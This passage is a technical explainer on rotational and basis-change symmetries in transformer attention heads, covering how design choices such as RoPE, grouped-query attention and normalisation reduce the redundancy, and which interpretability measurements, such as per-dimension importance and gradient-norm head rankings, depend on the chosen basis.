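# Rotational redundancy in transformer attention: what it is, how it hinders interpretation, and what happens when it is broken or removed

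## What is the rotational freedom in an attention head?

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that use an operation called attention to move information from one position in a text to another. Units called attention heads perform this operation, and each head has four matrices of learned numbers, called weights. A few lines of matrix algebra are enough to show that these matrices can be changed in matched pairs, for instance by rotating two of them together, without changing the model's output for any input. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, named this property "rotation symmetry" and used it to merge separately trained models. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, regard it as a nuisance and propose to break it.

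### How a head computes its output

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model keeps a vector of $d$ numbers. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that much of this research still uses, $d$ is 768. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its result to it. An attention layer contains several heads (12 in small GPT-2) that run in parallel. The layer adds their outputs together, so we can study one head at a time.

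A head works in a much smaller space, the head space, whose dimension $d_h$ is 64 in GPT-2. The residual-stream vector of token $i$ is a column $x_i$ of $d$ numbers. Three matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, each of size $d_h$ by $d$, turn it into a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. Very roughly, the query encodes what sort of token would be useful at position $i$, the key encodes what sort of token is there, and the value is the content to pass on.

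To find out how much token $i$ should draw on token $j$, the head takes the score $q_i^\top k_j$: it multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. It divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_h}$ and puts them through the softmax function, which exponentiates each one and divides by the total. The results are positive weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that sum to 1. The head then adds up the values in these proportions, and a fourth matrix $W_O$, of size $d$ by $d_h$, carries the mixture back to the residual stream. In one formula:

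$$\text{out}_i = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W_V x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_m / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}$$

In a GPT-style model, both sums run only over token $i$ and the tokens before it. The formula omits biases (learned constants that some models add to queries, keys and values) and any special treatment of token position inside the head. Biases don't affect the argument below because they rotate along with the weights, and Zhang and colleagues include them throughout their derivation. Some position encodings can affect it, because they restrict which transformations can be applied to queries and keys.

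### Two products and their factors

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ occur in the formula only as the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. The other two matrices also reduce to a product. Since $W_O$ is linear, we can move it inside the sum, and the head's output becomes $\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$. Elhage and colleagues based their analysis on these two products. The QK matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ determines which tokens the head attends to, and the OV matrix $W_O W_V$ determines what it writes when it attends to them.

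Only the products matter, but models store and train the factors because they have far fewer entries. In GPT-2, each product is a $d$ by $d$ matrix with 589,824 entries, while its two factors have 98,304 in total. The product also has rank at most 64, so most of its entries would be redundant. A product does not determine its factors, just as 12 can be either 3 times 4 or 2 times 6.

For matrices the ambiguity takes an exact form. Let $S$ be any invertible matrix of size $d_h$ by $d_h$. Replace $W_Q$ by $S W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $S^{-\top} W_K$, where $S^{-\top}$ is the inverse of the transpose of $S$. Then

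$$(S W_Q)^\top (S^{-\top} W_K) = W_Q^\top S^\top S^{-\top} W_K = W_Q^\top W_K .$$

Every score stays as it was, hence so does every attention weight. On the value side, replace $W_V$ by $S W_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_O S^{-1}$:

$$(W_O S^{-1})(S W_V) = W_O W_V .$$

The $S$ for queries and keys can differ from the $S$ for values and outputs, and each head in each layer has its own pair. (Some papers write tokens as rows instead of columns, which transposes these matrices but makes no substantive difference.) Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, applied such changes to trained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and the outputs stayed the same to machine precision. Changes that violated the matching rule produced large errors.

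A transformer's MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately, do not have this freedom to the same extent. Like a head, an MLP has one matrix that leads into an internal space and another that leads out, but between them a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. Rotating the vector before this function does not cancel with rotating it back afterwards. Zhang and colleagues point out that, in general, one can only reorder an MLP's internal coordinates without changing its output. A head also has a nonlinear step, the softmax, but it acts on the scores, which are already sums over the head-space coordinates.

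A rotation inside an attention head requires no changes outside that head. Rotating the residual stream can also leave the model's behaviour intact, at least in an idealised transformer, but every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream has to change with it. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) treats the two kinds of rotation separately for this reason.

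### A two-dimensional example

In a two-dimensional head space, a token with the query $q = (3, 1)$ and another with the key $k = (2, -1)$ have a score of $3 \times 2 + 1 \times (-1) = 5$. Rotating both vectors by 90 degrees counterclockwise turns the query into $(-1, 3)$ and the key into $(1, 2)$, and the score is still $-1 + 6 = 5$. Doubling the original query and halving the original key also preserves the score, since $(6, 2)$ and $(1, -0.5)$ give $6 - 1 = 5$. So does a shear, which slants the axes, if the key receives the compensating change. In the last row of the table, $S$ adds the query's second coordinate to its first, and $S^{-\top}$ subtracts the key's first coordinate from its second.

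| Change | Query | Key | Score | Sum of all squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (2, −1) | 6 − 1 = 5 | 15 |
| Quarter turn of both | (−1, 3) | (1, 2) | −1 + 6 = 5 | 15 |
| Double the query, halve the key | (6, 2) | (1, −0.5) | 6 − 1 = 5 | 41.25 |
| Shear the query, compensate in the key | (4, 1) | (2, −3) | 8 − 3 = 5 | 30 |

The query's first coordinate is 3, −1, 6 or 4 depending on the row, and the quarter turn lowers its contribution to the score from 6 to −1, but the score is the same in every row. This holds only if the key is transformed to match the query. If the query is turned and the key is not, the score becomes $-2 - 3 = -5$, and the head will attend to quite different tokens.

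The same example works for the value side. The head takes the dot product of each row of $W_O$ with the mixed value vector and adds the result to one coordinate of the residual stream. If the mixed value vector is $(3, 1)$ and the row is $(2, -1)$, the head adds 5 to that coordinate, and it still adds 5 after any of the changes in the table.

### Why rotations are a special case

The quarter turn differs from the other changes in the last column of the table. The original query and key have lengths $\sqrt{10}$ and $\sqrt{5}$, and the angle between them is 45 degrees. The quarter turn preserves both lengths and the angle. Doubling and halving changes the lengths but preserves the angle. The shear changes the lengths and widens the angle to about 70 degrees.

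Here, a rotation is a matrix $R$ with $R^\top R = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This definition includes reflections. In $n$ dimensions, these matrices form the group $O(n)$, which is part of the larger group $GL(n)$ of all invertible matrices. Because $R^{-\top} = R$ for a rotation, the query and key weights undergo the same change, and no separate compensation is needed.

The literature gives two symmetry groups for queries and keys, depending on whether both must be transformed by the same matrix. Silverstein and colleagues and François and Ravera apply a single matrix $S$ to both. The score then becomes $q^\top S^\top S k$, which equals $q^\top k$ for all queries and keys only if $S^\top S = I$, so the group is $O(d_h)$. In their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) allow a separate, compensating matrix for the keys. The queries can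 then be transformed by any invertible matrix, so the group is $GL(d_h)$. Both results are correct, but $GL(d_h)$ describes the full freedom to change queries and keys without changing the function the head computes.

Much of the discussion concerns rotations in particular because training depends on more than the function a head computes. Many training procedures include weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero and in effect penalises the sum of their squares. A rotation does not change this sum, because $\|R W_Q\|^2 = \text{tr}(W_Q^\top R^\top R W_Q) = \|W_Q\|^2$, where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix and tr is the sum of its diagonal. A stretch or a shear generally does change it. Weight decay therefore favours some versions of a head over other, functionally identical ones, but never one rotated version over another. Among all ways to factor a given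 QK matrix, those with the smallest sum of squares differ from each other only by a rotation.

Gradients behave in a similar way. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that multiplying a head's query weights by a constant and dividing its key weights by the same constant scales the two gradients in opposite directions. In the example, suppose we train the four coordinates of $q$ and $k$ directly and take a small gradient step of size $\eta$ to raise the score. To first order, the score rises by $\eta$ times the sum of the squares of the four coordinates. This is $15\eta$ for both the original and the quarter turn but $41.25\eta$ after doubling and halving, so the stretched head learns at a different speed even though it computes the same thing.

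An optimiser with momentum accumulates past gradients into a velocity for each weight. Silverstein and colleagues describe this process as the motion of a particle whose kinetic energy is proportional to the sum of the squared velocities. A fixed rotation of the weights also rotates the velocities and leaves this energy unchanged, so rotations are symmetries of the motion as well as of the model. Silverstein and colleagues start from this symmetry to argue that the redundancy can slow some optimisers down.

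### Orbits, invariants and preferred bases

A model's orbit is the set of all weight settings that can be reached from it by its symmetries. Every point on the orbit computes the same function. For example, if a head had a single query weight $a$ and a single key weight $b$, with $ab = 6$, its orbit would be the hyperbola of all pairs whose product is 6. Rotations in one dimension can only change the signs of the weights, so they can take $(2, 3)$ only to $(-2, -3)$. In two or more dimensions, rotations also form a continuum, so a head can move continuously along its orbit.

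An invariant is a quantity that has the same value everywhere on the orbit. The QK and OV matrices are invariants, and so is anything computed from them alone. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, compares this to physics, where theories often have fewer observable quantities than parameters. Whether a quantity is invariant depends on which changes one allows. Rotating a query preserves its length but can change its individual coordinates, while stretching it can change both.

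A preferred basis, often called a "privileged basis", is a set of axes that the architecture or training procedure treats differently from other axes. The nonlinearity in an MLP creates one because it acts on each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues argue that the residual stream, queries, keys and values have no preferred basis, so inspecting their coordinates one at a time makes little sense.

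That conclusion is about the architecture, and it may not hold after training. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, about 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual-stream coordinates reached extreme values. If no direction were special, large features should be spread over many coordinates. Their experiments gave evidence against layer normalisation and rounding errors as the cause, and they tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales the update of each weight separately. A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, makes this explanation plausible with a thought experiment in which a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards. Plain stochastic gradient descent gives the same model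 as it would without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. The 2023 measurements concern the residual stream, not head space, but Adam rescales updates to attention-head weights in the same way, so the axes of a trained head may not be entirely arbitrary.

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internals. An explanation in terms of invariants holds for every set of weights on the orbit, but one in terms of individual head-space coordinates may describe only the point on the orbit where training happened to stop, unless the architecture or the optimiser favoured those coordinates.

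## How large is the redundancy, and which design choices shrink it?

Mathematicians have shown that, in standard attention, the only changes to the weights that preserve a layer's function are paired changes of basis within each head and reorderings of the heads. Two layers that compute the same function therefore have the same QK and OV matrices, apart from the order of the heads. Several features of recent models reduce the freedom to change basis, mostly on the query-key side.

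### Why standard attention has no other symmetries

Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved the result while designing networks that take another network's weights as their input. They consider a layer of $h$ heads, with $d_k$ coordinates for queries and keys and $d_v$ for values (both are 64 in GPT-2). Suppose two such layers give the same output for every sequence of every length. Then we can turn one into the other by reordering its heads and applying, within each head, one invertible matrix to the query-key pair and another to the value-output pair. The symmetry group is therefore

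$$S_h \times GL(d_k)^h \times GL(d_v)^h ,$$

where $S_h$ contains the $h!$ possible orderings of the heads.

The theorem assumes that the head space is no larger than the residual stream, that the QK and OV matrices have the highest rank their factors allow (64 in GPT-2), and that no two heads in a layer have the same QK matrix.

The proof subtracts one layer from the other, which gives an attention layer with $2h$ heads that outputs zero for every input. Tran and colleagues show that if all the QK matrices in such a layer are distinct, all its OV matrices must be zero. The QK matrices are distinct within each original layer, so any two that are equal must come from different layers. We can merge each such pair of heads into a single head, whose OV matrix is the difference of the two. All the QK matrices are now distinct, so every OV matrix is zero. Paired heads therefore have equal OV matrices,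 and every head has a partner, because an unpaired head would still have its original full-rank OV matrix, which is not zero.

If $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the same matrix in both layers and has rank $d_k$, the rows of the two query matrices span the same subspace of the residual stream. One query matrix is then an invertible matrix $S$ times the other, and the corresponding key matrix must be multiplied by $S^{-\top}$ to keep the product the same.

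The step about distinct QK matrices relies on a property of exponentials. For example, no linear combination of $e^{2t}$ and $e^{3t}$ is zero for all $t$ unless both coefficients are zero. Attention weights are ratios of exponentials, so multiplying out the denominators gives a sum of exponentials with polynomial coefficients, and similar reasoning applies to that sum. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to prove a more general version of the result that also covers position encodings.

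The assumptions are needed. For example, if two heads had the same QK matrix, they would attend to the same tokens in the same proportions, and only the sum of their OV matrices would matter, so we could move any amount from one OV matrix to the other without changing the output. Random initial weights avoid such coincidences almost surely, but training could in principle produce them. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, trained small GPT-style models on Shakespeare's text for 5,000 steps and found no loss of rank in the query and key weights with either of two optimisers. This is only weak evidence about large models. The theorem would still apply to a head whose QK matrix is close to a matrix of lower rank, but many other changes to that head's weights would almost preserve its function.

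The 2024 theorem is about attention without a causal mask, the rule that stops tokens from attending to later ones. The same result for GPT-style attention, which uses the mask, follows from it. The last token can attend to the whole sequence even with the mask, so the mask doesn't affect its output, and we can move any token to the end by reordering the sequence.

Wang and Wang derive the same group by showing that any symmetry must preserve the attention weights up to a reordering of heads, and that the query-key and value-output changes are independent. The GPT-2 tests mentioned earlier fit this result, but alone they rule out only the changes tested.

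### How many of GPT-2's parameters are redundant

An invertible 64 by 64 matrix has 4,096 free entries. A rotation has only $64 \times 63 / 2 = 2{,}016$ free numbers, because its columns must have length 1 and be perpendicular to each other. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads, and each head allows two independent changes:

$$144 \times 2 \times 2{,}016 = 580{,}608 \quad \text{(rotations)}$$

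$$144 \times 2 \times 4{,}096 = 1{,}179{,}648 \quad \text{(invertible changes)}$$

The larger number is about 1% of the model's 124 million parameters. Reordering the heads does not add to this number, because the orderings are discrete. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026) justifies this way of counting: for generic weights, every transformation in the group except the identity changes the weights, so each dimension of the group gives one dimension of the orbit.

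We can check the count on a single QK matrix. The singular value decomposition expresses a 768 by 768 matrix of rank 64 as 64 positive numbers and two sets of 64 perpendicular unit vectors. Each set has $768 \times 64 = 49{,}152$ coordinates, but requiring the vectors to be perpendicular and have unit length reduces the number that are free by 2,080. This leaves $2 \times 47{,}072 + 64 = 94{,}208$ free numbers in total. The query and key weights have 98,304 entries, which is 4,096 more.

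Papers that allow only rotations of queries and keys imply smaller totals for the same architecture. François and Ravera combine these rotations with any invertible change of values and outputs, which would give GPT-2 880,128 redundant dimensions. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) considers only rotations on both sides, which gives 580,608. Restricting a side to rotations leaves out the stretches and shears, which account for 2,080 of that side's 4,096 dimensions in each head. The full group includes them, so the right total for standard attention is 1,179,648.

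The redundant share of the attention weights also depends on the number of heads. Morrow shows that it is $1/(2H)$ for $H$ heads in the usual design, where the heads divide the width of the residual stream equally. For GPT-2's 12 heads, this is 1/24, or about 4% of its 28.3 million attention weights. For a single head as wide as the residual stream, it would be one half. Doubling the width of each head without changing the number of heads quadruples the number of redundant dimensions. Morrow calculates that widening the heads from 32 to 256 coordinates raised this number from 0.26 million to 16.8 million in a series of models that Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained in 2020.

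However, using many narrow heads limits what each head can express. A head with one coordinate has almost no redundancy, but its QK matrix has rank 1, so it can express only a very simple attention pattern.

### Rotary position embeddings

Without position information, attention cannot distinguish one word order from another. The original transformer and GPT-2 add a position vector to each token's residual stream before the first layer. Tran and colleagues (2026) point out that adding these vectors leaves the symmetry group unchanged. The addition only shifts the inputs, and the theorem already holds for all inputs.

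RoPE works inside the head instead. It divides the 64 coordinates of a query or key into 32 pairs, each of which forms a plane, and turns the $m$-th plane by an angle $t\theta_m$ for a token at position $t$. Each plane has its own frequency $\theta_m$. We can write all these turns as one matrix $R(t)$. For a query at position $t$ and a key at position $s$, the score becomes

$$\left(R(t) W_Q x\right)^\top \left(R(s) W_K y\right) = x^\top W_Q^\top R(s-t)\, W_K y .$$

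There is now a matrix between the query and key weights, and it depends on the distance between the two tokens. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, derive which changes of basis survive. Replace $W_Q$ by $S W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $S' W_K$. The scores stay the same for all inputs only if

$$S^\top R(\tau)\, S' = R(\tau) \quad \text{for every distance } \tau .$$

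At distance 0, $R$ is the identity, so $S' = S^{-\top}$ as before. Putting this into the condition for the other distances gives

$$R(\tau)\, S^{-\top} = S^{-\top} R(\tau) .$$

In other words, $S^{-\top}$ must commute with every position rotation: it must make no difference which of the two we apply first.

To see which matrices do this, we can write the two coordinates of each plane as one complex number $z$, so that RoPE multiplies $z$ by $e^{i\tau\theta_m}$. The part of $S^{-\top}$ that maps plane $m$ into plane $n$ has the form $uz + v\bar z$, with $u$ and $v$ complex and $\bar z$ the conjugate of $z$. Applying RoPE first and then this map gives $u e^{i\tau\theta_m} z + v e^{-i\tau\theta_m} \bar z$, while the reverse order gives $e^{i\tau\theta_n}(uz + v\bar z)$. Because RoPE's frequencies are positive and at most 1, the $v$ terms are equal at every distance only if $v = 0$. The $u$ terms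 are equal at every distance only if $u = 0$ or $\theta_m = \theta_n$, and different planes have different frequencies. So $S^{-\top}$ keeps the planes separate and multiplies each by a complex number, which rotates the plane and scales it evenly.

Each of the 32 planes can thus be rotated by one angle and scaled by one factor, so a head has 64 degrees of freedom on the query-key side instead of 4,096. If only rotations are allowed, it has 32 instead of 2,016.

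In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the query $(3, 1)$ and the key $(2, -1)$ have a score of 5. If the second token is far enough away that RoPE turns its key by 90 degrees, to $(1, 2)$, the score is $3 + 2 = 5$ again. Turning or evenly scaling the original pair preserves both scores, but the shear preserves only the score at distance 0. It gave the query $(4, 1)$ and the key $(2, -3)$, which also have a score of 5, but after the 90-degree turn the key is $(3, 2)$ and the score is 14.

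This derivation considers one head at a time. Tran and colleagues' 2026 theorem shows that reordering the heads is the only additional symmetry of a whole layer, under assumptions similar to those for standard attention. Wang and Wang find the same symmetry group for models with RoPE.

RoPE doesn't rotate the values, so the value-output side keeps all 4,096 dimensions of redundancy. *GaugeQuant* (2026) describes a method for storing models at lower numerical precision. The method rotates values and outputs to reduce extreme numbers, but not queries and keys, because the few angles RoPE leaves free there would not help much.

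The figure of 64 holds only if all frequencies are different. Yao and colleagues note that if $m$ planes had the same frequency, any invertible complex $m$ by $m$ matrix could mix them, which gives $2m^2$ dimensions. Coordinates that RoPE does not rotate have even more freedom. If RoPE rotated only 16 of a head's 64 coordinates, any invertible matrix could still act on the other 48, and the query-key side would have $48^2 + 16 = 2{,}320$ dimensions.

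Tran and colleagues also argue that less symmetry makes attention with RoPE more expressive, and that this helps explain its popularity. By dimension count, the same 98,304 query and key weights do describe more distinct functions with RoPE. However, a head whose scores always change with distance can't in general reproduce a head that ignores distance, so neither kind of attention can express everything the other can. Morrow more cautiously treats the smaller redundancy as a side effect that could contribute to RoPE's success.

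### Sharing keys and values between heads

A transformer generating text must store the keys and values of all earlier tokens. To save memory, many models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. If we replace the shared $W_K$ by $S^{-\top} W_K$, we must replace the query weights $W_Q$ of every head in the group by $S W_Q$, with the same $S$. Likewise, changing the shared $W_V$ requires the same compensating change in every head's $W_O$. This reduces the redundancy from one choice of basis per head to one per group.

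Llama 2 70B has 64 query heads per layer but only 8 key-value heads, each with 128 coordinates. Morrow calculates that sharing key-value heads reduces a layer's query-key redundancy from 1,048,576 dimensions to 131,072. These figures leave out RoPE, which Llama 2 also uses. Sharing and RoPE together leave only $8 \times 128 = 1{,}024$ dimensions on the query-key side, compared with 131,072 on the value-output side.

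The table applies the same rules to a model with GPT-2's layers and heads. In the rows with grouped-query attention, each layer's 12 query heads share 4 key-value heads.

| Design | Query-key | Value-output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 589,824 | 589,824 | 1,179,648 |
| RoPE | 9,216 | 589,824 | 599,040 |
| Grouped-query attention | 196,608 | 196,608 | 393,216 |
| Both | 3,072 | 196,608 | 199,680 |

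Multiplying the query weights by a constant and dividing the key weights by it leaves the attention scores unchanged in all four designs, because scaling commutes with every rotation. *Same Function, Different Gradients* and *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) both use this to extend their analyses to modern architectures. With grouped-query attention, all query heads in a group must be scaled by the same constant.

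### Normalised queries and keys

Some models normalise queries and keys before taking the dot product, which keeps the scores from growing too large. In the common form that *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) describes, the head divides each query by the root mean square (rms) of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. It does the same to each key. Leaving aside RoPE, the usual factor of $\sqrt{d_h}$ and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

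$$\frac{q^\top \Gamma k}{\text{rms}(q)\,\text{rms}(k)} ,$$

where $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the query gains times the key gains.

The theorems above don't cover this case, because a nonlinear step now separates the weights from the dot product. If replacing $q$ by $Sq$ and $k$ by $S'k$ leaves every score unchanged, then scores of zero must stay zero, which requires $S^\top \Gamma S' = c\,\Gamma$ for some constant $c$. This multiplies the numerator by $c$ for every query and key, so the denominator must change by the same factor. That is possible only if $S$ stretches all queries equally and $S'$ stretches all keys equally. Each is therefore a rotation times a number, which rules out shears and uneven stretches.

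The gains restrict the rotations as well. If all entries of $\Gamma$ are equal, we can apply any rotation to the queries as long as we apply the same one to the keys. If the entries all differ in size, a rotation that mixes coordinates changes the numerator, so only sign flips are left. If we may also change the gains, we can reorder the coordinates too. Gains usually start at 1, so a model without RoPE has the full rotational freedom at the start of training and loses it as the gains become unequal.

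Normalisation also adds some freedom. The lengths of queries and keys no longer matter, so we can rescale the query weights without compensating in the keys. We can also increase the query gains and decrease the key gains to compensate, though the heads of a layer usually share their gains and so must all change together. Together, these freedoms are tiny compared with the 4,096 dimensions of freedom in a standard head. The value-output side again keeps its full freedom.

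### Learned biases

With biases, the query becomes $q = W_Q x + b_Q$ and the key becomes $k = W_K y + b_K$. Multiplying both $W_Q$ and $b_Q$ by $S$, and both $W_K$ and $b_K$ by $S^{-\top}$, turns $q$ into $Sq$ and $k$ into $S^{-\top} k$, which leaves the score unchanged. We can also treat the bias as an extra column of the weight matrix that multiplies a constant input of 1, as Tran and colleagues do in their 2026 experiments. Learned biases therefore preserve the symmetry. A fixed bias breaks it because it cannot change with the weights, and Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam base their proposal on this.

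Some learned biases are also redundant. In a model without RoPE, the key bias adds $q_i^\top b_K$ to every score of token $i$. This term is the same for every token that $i$ attends to, so the softmax cancels it. Because the attention weights sum to 1, the value bias adds the constant vector $W_O b_V$ to the head's output, and the layer's output bias could add the same vector. In GPT-2, this makes another 18,432 parameters redundant. In Morrow's training runs, the gradients of the key biases were zero up to rounding error, as expected, while those of the query biases were not.

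In a model with RoPE, the key bias affects attention. Its contribution to the score is $q_i^\top R(j-i)\, b_K$, which varies with the key's position $j$ and so no longer cancels in the softmax.

### LayerNorm and the basis of the residual stream

Most transformers also normalise the residual stream before each attention and MLP layer. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm only divides by their root mean square. Both then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. Because this normalisation happens before the head's weights are applied, the head receives the same input whatever basis it uses internally. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* makes this point for RMSNorm, and Wang and Wang make it for LayerNorm.

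All layers must share any change of basis for the residual stream. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) derives this from the skip connections, which carry the stream unchanged past each layer. GPT-2 could therefore have at most one independent choice of basis for the stream, compared with 288 inside its heads.

MLP nonlinearities restrict changes of basis inside the MLP, but they don't prevent a rotation of the residual stream, because the MLP's input matrix can undo the rotation before the nonlinearity and its output matrix can restore it afterwards. The biases that layers add to the stream can rotate with it. François and Ravera nevertheless list biases and MLP nonlinearities, along with LayerNorm, among the features that prevent arbitrary changes of the stream's basis.

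Normalisation is the main design choice that shrinks the redundancy. Dividing by a vector's length rules out stretches and shears, since they change some lengths more than others. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which removes the vector's component along the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so it allows only rotations that leave this direction in place.

The gains restrict the redundancy even more. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that RMSNorm commutes with every rotation if all coordinates share one gain. When each coordinate has its own gain, a rotation generally makes the diagonal gain matrix non-diagonal, and the architecture has no place to store the result. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) finds that for generic gains, the only remaining symmetries are reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates. LayerNorm also rules out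 independent sign flips, because they change the mean.

We can get around this by multiplying the gains into the weight matrix that always follows the normalisation. The gains can then all be set to 1, and we can rotate freely. Whether a model has rotational freedom in its residual stream therefore depends on whether we allow this step. The step fails in GPT-2 because the model uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce the output, so multiplying the final gains into it would also change the embeddings.

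van Nierop assumes that the two ends of the model can change separately and counts $767 \times 766 / 2 = 293{,}761$ additional dimensions for GPT-2, or 1,473,409 in total. The same method gives 201 million for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, but this ignores RoPE, which removes about 83 million of them.

We don't yet know the full symmetry group of a complete transformer. Wang and Wang describe it as the product of the groups of all attention layers, but this leaves out rotations of the residual stream. It also leaves out a symmetry that Shirodkar uses, which multiplies a normalisation gain by a constant and divides the weights that read that coordinate by the same constant. Tran and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no complete characterisation across layers. The counts for attention heads are exact for single layers but only lower bounds on the redundancy of a whole transformer.

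## Which readings of a model does the redundancy make unreliable?

A measurement describes the function a model computes only if it stays the same when we change the basis inside a head, which we can check by making the change and measuring again. Some common measurements respond differently to rotations than to other changes of basis, so the table lists rotations separately. Its third column covers all the other changes, the simplest of which is multiplying the queries by a constant and dividing the keys by the same constant.

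| Measurement | After a rotation | After a stretch or shear | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single weight in a head | changes | changes | Each new weight combines up to 64 old ones |
| One coordinate of a query, key or value | changes | changes | The axes move |
| Importance of one head-space dimension | changes | changes | Its share of the score depends on the axes |
| Length of a query | same | changes | Rotations preserve lengths |
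| Norm of a head's weight gradients | same | changes | When a matrix grows, its gradient shrinks |
| Euclidean sharpness | same | changes | A rotation turns a ball of nearby weights into a ball, a stretch turns it into an ellipsoid |
| Outputs and loss | same | same | The function is the same |
| Attention patterns | same | same | They depend only on the scores |
| QK and OV matrices | same | same | The change of basis cancels in the product |
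| Effect of removing a whole head | same | same | The head wrote the same vector to the residual stream |
| Gradient of the loss with respect to the input | same | same | It is the derivative of an unchanged function |

Interventions on a whole head-space vector are also reliable. For example, researchers sometimes copy a head's mixed value vector from one run of a model into another to find out what information it carries. Copying all 64 coordinates has the same effect in every basis, because $W_O$ undoes the change of basis, but the effect of copying only the 17th coordinate depends on the basis.

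### The importance of a single dimension

In the first section, a quarter turn of the query $q = (3, 1)$ and the key $k = (2, -1)$ lowered the first dimension's contribution to the score from 6 to $-1$. We can work out what other rotations do. A rotation makes the first coordinate measure the component along some unit vector $r$, so that dimension contributes $(r \cdot q)(r \cdot k)$. As $r$ varies, this ranges between

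$$\frac{q \cdot k \pm \|q\|\,\|k\|}{2} = \frac{5 \pm \sqrt{50}}{2},$$

or from about $-1.04$ to $6.04$. If we also allow stretches and shears, the contribution can be any number at all. The score is 5 throughout.

Kim (2026) proves a general version of this in *Same Function, Different Gradients*. Deleting one dimension from a head's queries and keys changes the QK matrix by an amount that depends on the basis. Measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), the change can be any size from the matrix's smallest nonzero singular value upwards, with no upper limit. Kim also shows that a change of basis preserves the contributions of the individual dimensions, apart from their order, only if it just rescales and reorders the dimensions, which almost no rotation does.

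Ranking a head's 64 dimensions by importance shows little about the function the head computes, unless something in training, such as Adam, has favoured the axes we happen to be using.

### How rescaling changes gradients

The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as we change that weight. Besides using gradients for training, people use their size to measure importance. They prune heads with small gradients, and they use gradient size to decide where an adapter needs more parameters and to look for unusual training examples.

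Suppose we replace $W_Q$ by $W_Q' = c\,W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $W_K' = W_K / c$, for some positive number $c$. Adding a small matrix $\Delta$ to $W_Q'$ has the same effect on the model as adding $\Delta / c$ to the original $W_Q$. The gradients therefore become

$$\nabla_{W_Q'} L = \frac{1}{c}\, \nabla_{W_Q} L, \qquad \nabla_{W_K'} L = c\, \nabla_{W_K} L .$$

With $c = 10$, the query gradient becomes ten times smaller and the key gradient ten times larger. The value and output gradients change in the same way.

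One might hope that the two effects cancel if we combine both gradients into a single score for the head. They don't. Let $a$ and $b$ be the squared norms of the original query and key gradients. The squared joint norm is

$$S(c)^2 = \frac{a}{c^2} + b\,c^2 .$$

This has a minimum of $2\sqrt{ab}$, at $c^2 = \sqrt{a/b}$, and grows without limit as $c$ becomes very large or very small. In the two-dimensional example, where we differentiate the score itself, $a = 5$ and $b = 10$, so the joint norm can take any value from 3.76 upwards.

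Rescaling the heads can therefore make gradient norms rank them in any order. Each head has a minimum score, and choosing its $c$ can give it any score above that minimum. To prove that any order is possible, Kim picks a number $T$ larger than all the minimums, then gives the head that should come last a score of $T + \varepsilon$, the next one up $T + 2\varepsilon$, and so on. Solving a quadratic equation for each head gives the required $c$. The model's outputs stay the same because the rescaling doesn't change any head's QK matrix.

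The theorem holds for models that use RoPE. It assumes that both gradients of every head are nonzero and that we can scale the heads independently. Under grouped-query attention, the heads in a group share a scale, so we can put the groups in any order but not the individual heads.

Kim applied the construction to DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Scales between 0.159 and 4.53 were enough to reverse the ranking of all 12 heads in a layer. No prediction changed, and no output changed by more than 0.000008.

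### An audit of trained models

The theorem describes the worst case. To test scales that were not chosen to produce a particular ranking, Kim rescaled the heads of trained models and compared gradient-based decisions before and after. Each comparison began with a check that the outputs matched up to rounding error, because otherwise any later difference could be due to a faulty transformation.

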